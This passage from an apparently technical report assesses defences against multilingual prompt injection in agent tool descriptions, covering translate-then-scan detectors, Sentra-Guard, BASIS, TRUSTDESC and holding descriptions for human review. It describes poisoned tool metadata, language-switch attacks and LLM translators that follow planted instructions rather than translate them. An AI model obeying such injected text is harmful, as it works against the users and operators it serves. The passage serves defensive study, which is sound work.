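With these invented values, translation helps a great deal but still leaves recall 16 points below the English figure. Each 10-point increase in $p$ adds 6.5 points of recall. A multilingual detector with 90% recall on the original text would do better than this system unless $p$ rose above about 0.92.

The formula slightly overestimates recall because it uses the same $r_0$ for untranslated and badly translated attacks. A bad translation may lose the instruction altogether. If recall were 30% on the 5% of attacks that stayed untranslated but only 10% on the 19% that were badly translated, overall recall would be about 76%.

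### Scanning both the original and the translation

A system can also scan both the original and the translation, and flag the text if either scan flags it. Recall can't fall as long as the thresholds stay the same, but the gain depends on whether the two scans miss different attacks. The table continues the invented example. It assumes that misses are independent when the translation is faithful, and that the other 24% of attacks reach the scanner untranslated.

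| What the system scans | Recall |
|---|---|
| Original only, with the English detector | 30% |
| Original only, with a multilingual detector | 70% |
| Translation only, with the English detector | 79% |
| Both, with the English detector | 81% |
| Translation with the English detector, original with the multilingual one | About 92% |

Running the English detector a second time adds little, because the second scan is weak and repeats the first whenever translation fails. A multilingual detector can catch some of the attacks missed in those cases, even if its recall is lower than that of translate-then-scan.

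False positives also add up. If each scan flags 1% of harmless descriptions, the two together flag between 1% and 2%. An English detector that flags 20% of harmless Hindi texts would bring the combined rate to at least 20%. To keep the total to no more than 1%, a team could set each scan to 0.5%. In the earlier example with normally distributed scores, this would lower the English detector's recall from 95% to 92%.

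If ShieldGemma had scanned both the original code-mixed image prompts from Rastogi and colleagues and their English translations, it would have flagged 7.0% of them, up from 5.5% with the translations alone. The Perspective API would have flagged 25.9%, up from 20.9%. The number of extra false alarms is unknown because there is no matching set of harmless prompts.

### Sentra-Guard's results

Sentra-Guard runs three checks on the English translation. It compares the prompt with stored harmful and harmless examples, runs a fine-tuned classifier, and uses a general-purpose classifier to test whether "harmful" or "safe" fits better. It adds the three weighted scores, blocks prompts that score above a threshold, and sends uncertain ones to a person.

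Hasan and colleagues claim that Sentra-Guard supports more than 100 languages, but they tested five, none of them low-resource. The table shows the percentage of attacks that Sentra-Guard detected when it protected each of four language models. The researchers did not test every combination of language and model.

| Protected model | English | French | Spanish | Arabic | Hindi |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
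| GPT-4o | 99.1 | 98.7 | | 97.5 | |
| Gemini Flash | | | 98.2 | | 96.8 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 99.5 | 98.1 | | | |
| Mistral 7B | 96.5 | | 96.2 | 94.3 | |

The paper reports that detection rates for Arabic and Hindi exceeded 94%. It also states that detection exceeded 96% in every combination, but this is wrong for Mistral 7B in Arabic. False-positive rates were between 0.6% and 2.1%.

For the same protected model, detection was at most 2.2 points lower in another language than in English. It varied more between models, and in English was 3 points higher for Claude 3 Opus than for Mistral 7B. This is odd, because a detector that reads only the prompt should give the same result whatever model it protects. Either the prompts differed between models or the detection rate also depended on the models' responses.

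The small drops outside English suggest that the whole system works well in these languages, but they don't show how much translation contributes. Hasan and colleagues call the translation layer critical, but they didn't measure its benefit by running the same three checks on the untranslated prompts. Their comparison without a defence, in which 78.5% to 93.5% of attacks succeeded, removes the whole detector and leaves only the language model. The checks might have caught many French and Spanish attacks without translation, since both languages share an alphabet and much vocabulary with English.

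The test may also have been too easy. Hasan and colleagues write that they reserved a second dataset for evaluation, but also that they drew training examples from it. They set aside 15% of their main dataset, HarmBench-28K, for testing. If the dataset contains about 28,000 prompts, as its name suggests, the test portion should contain about 4,200. Their error analysis covers 24,145 harmful prompts, so some of these may have been in the training data. If the non-English prompts were machine translations of English ones, translating them back would also have produced text close to the originals.

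Hasan and colleagues acknowledge that translation may not preserve an attack's meaning in low-resource or heavily code-mixed text. They report no separate detection rate for either, so their results give no reason to expect 94% recall in Amharic or romanised Hindi.

### Other comparisons with and without translation

*LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages* (2026), a literature review, describes 2025 experiments on detecting toxic text in which translating the text into English and then classifying it worked better than multilingual classifiers in most low-resource languages. This result may not carry over to prompt injection, because a planted instruction can disappear if the translator turns a command into a description, whereas an insult may still be recognisable in a clumsy translation.

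Testing the same prompts in English and another language shows roughly how much perfect translation could improve detection. In Shan and Yang's test, it would help OpenAI's moderation service by about 30 points, but the service would still miss 40% of the harmful prompts.

Translation would help other models much less. Azime and colleagues tested Sunflower Qwen3.5 27B, a model adapted to African languages, on sorting prompts by type of harm. Its F1 was 58% in English and 55% in the African languages, so even perfect translation would add only about 3 points, and translation errors could easily erase that gain. Translation therefore probably helps most when a detector is strong in English and weak in other languages.

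The earlier test of harmful requests to fetch web pages fits this pattern, since translation helped in Igbo, where the gap was large, but not in Chinese, where it was small.

### When the translator is a language model

A language model that translates an untrusted tool description is vulnerable to prompt injection, just as the agent is. If it follows the planted instruction instead of translating it, the scanner may receive English text with no trace of the attack. Sentra-Guard's design treats the translator as trusted, so it does not account for this risk.

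Miceli-Barone and Sun (2024), in *A test suite of prompt injection attacks for LLM-based machine translation*, tested prompt injection on systems from a 2024 translation competition. The systems had to translate questions, and two attacks were meant to make the systems answer them instead. One attack was a plain instruction, and the other imitated the start of a new task. The table shows how often a language model judged the output to be an answer.

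| Type of system | No attack | Plain instruction | Imitated new task |
|---|---|---|---|
| General language models | 6% | 46% | 39% |
| Language models tuned for translation | 6% | 26% | 31% |
| Other or unknown architectures | 6% | 22% | 30% |
| Commercial online services | 7% | 14% | 32% |

The 6% to 7% without an attack is probably mostly judge errors. Commercial services resisted the plain instruction far better than general language models did, but their lead shrank to 7 points with the imitated task. None of the systems translated into English, which is the direction a scanner needs, and newer systems may behave differently.

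More recent results suggest that open models still have this weakness. *BASIS* (Qin, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested six models with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters on translation, summarisation, sentiment classification and reading comprehension. It gave each combination of model, task and prompt a robustness score equal to 1 minus the average predicted probability that an injection succeeds.

Translation was the least robust task. Its average score was 0.27 with the weakest prompt and 0.49 with the strongest, compared with 0.62 and 0.83 for reading comprehension. If the predictions were accurate on average, about half of the injections succeeded against translation even with the strongest prompt. The exact share depends on how Qin and colleagues distinguished translating an instruction from following it. Their models were small by current standards, so the figures may not apply to frontier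 models.

The most effective prompts repeated the task after the untrusted text and added an explicit safety rule. Delimiters around the text did not reliably help. A team that translates with a language model should therefore include both the repetition and the rule, but shouldn't expect them to stop every attack.

One way to look for hijacking is to check whether the translator can still repeat a known key, but a correct key doesn't prove that the translation is safe. A detector of this kind that Qin and colleagues tested had an AUROC of 0.98 with Gemma 2 2B but only 0.50 with all three Qwen3 models, which repeated the key even when the text contained an injection.

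*Aligning Large Language Models to Low-Resource Languages through LLM-Based Selective Translation* (2025) reports that language models often refuse to translate unsafe content, while Google's conventional translation service usually translates it. Al Sahili and colleagues report that 978 of 6,820 translations of conversations and jailbreak-style prompts failed automatic checks in their production run. The failures included refusals and missing messages, and all but four passed after repeated attempts. If a scanner receives no translation, it should hold the tool description.

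Softening is harder to notice because the output looks like a normal translation. Al Sahili and colleagues had a different model label each English prompt and each translation as harmful or harmless, without seeing the other version. Of the prompts it labelled harmful in English, 6.7% became harmless after translation. Much of this may be due to the model's inconsistent labelling, since its labels differed from the original ones on 11.3% of the English prompts. When the same model compared both versions side by side, it rated only 0.3% of the safety prompts and conversations as softened, but models used this way tend to be lenient. These translations also went from English into other languages, the opposite direction from translating text into English before scanning.

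A language model is probably less likely to refuse or soften a translation of a poisoned tool description than of a jailbreak, because an instruction to send a file may contain nothing that looks harmful. The greater risk is that the model follows the instruction instead of translating it. A dedicated translation system is therefore likely a better choice than a general language model, but a team should still test it on descriptions with planted instructions.

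Sentra-Guard took at most 56 milliseconds per prompt, while five language models that Al Sahili and colleagues timed had median times of 1.2 to 10.9 seconds. Both are fast enough for a metadata scanner, so speed need not be the deciding factor.

### Holding descriptions in unexpected languages

A team can avoid automatic translation by holding any tool metadata written in an unexpected language for human review. The system then only has to identify the language, without detecting the attack itself. For example, a company that normally uses tools described in English and German would hold a Thai description until someone who reads Thai had checked it.

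This does not stop attacks in the expected languages. In the language-switch attacks that Shaikh and Montaruli tested, this company could have held the Chinese text but would have let the German text through. Text that mixes languages is also a problem. A simple check for Chinese characters would find a Chinese sentence in an English description, but a romanised Hindi sentence is much harder to spot.

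Most of the burden falls on honest developers. Suppose the company receives 1,000 new descriptions, 100 of them in unexpected languages, and one of those 100 is poisoned. The rule holds 99 honest descriptions to stop one attack, and its false-positive rate for harmless tools in those languages is 100% by design. At 10 minutes each, the 100 reviews take about 17 hours.

The burden could be heavy for Chinese developers, because many MCP tools have Mandarin descriptions. Some would wait, while others would switch to English even if they write it less well, which could make their tools harder for agents to use. It would be fairer to expect Japanese from a Japanese developer and hold the description only if its language later changes. But an attacker could still publish a poisoned Japanese description from the start, so the company would need to scan it another way.

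### Writing new descriptions from the code

*TRUSTDESC* (Ye, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) discards the developer's description and generates a new one from the tool's code. The language of the original description then no longer matters, and honest developers can keep writing in their own language.

The system first finds the function that starts the tool and extracts the code that function can reach. A language model removes parts the tool never uses, such as an option that no call sets. The system then deletes comments and built-in documentation, shortens names to 20 characters and filters out promotional words like "best". A language model writes a summary, a list of functions and an input schema from what remains. Finally, an agent runs test tasks based on the claims in the new description, and the system removes any claim that proves false.

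The new descriptions worked at least as well as the original ones. Ye and colleagues tested 52 tools from 12 MCP servers on 208 tasks. An agent completed 84.1% of the tasks with the original descriptions and an average of 87.7% with the new ones. Half of the tasks came from the new descriptions, which may have favoured them slightly. Generating a tool's description with Gemini 3 Flash cost about 1.3 cents and took 26 seconds.

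Ye and colleagues also applied the system to seven publicly known poisoned tools. Five contained planted instructions. The other two only exaggerated the tool's qualities, which an injection detector might not flag in any language. None of the new descriptions kept the harmful or misleading text. But with only seven tools, a method that worked two-thirds of the time would still succeed on all of them about 6% of the time. The key phrases Ye and colleagues list from these attacks are all in English.

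Language could still matter, because an attacker can put text in the code. Ye and colleagues assume that existing defences will catch explicit instructions there, but those defences may be weaker outside English. Their paper describes no step for removing other text in the code, such as error messages. A useful test would be to write instructions in several languages, plant them in error messages, and check whether any reach the new description.

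The system's main limitation is that it needs source code, and it can currently analyse only Python and TypeScript. It also assumes that the code does nothing malicious when it runs. Ye and colleagues exclude remote and closed-source tools, and they dropped 8 of the 20 sampled servers because these were remote or required a paid account.

A team could therefore generate new descriptions for the tools whose code it has and hold only the rest for review. If it could do this for 60 of the 100 descriptions in the invented example, generating them with Gemini 3 Flash would cost less than a dollar, and the reviews would take about 7 hours instead of 17.
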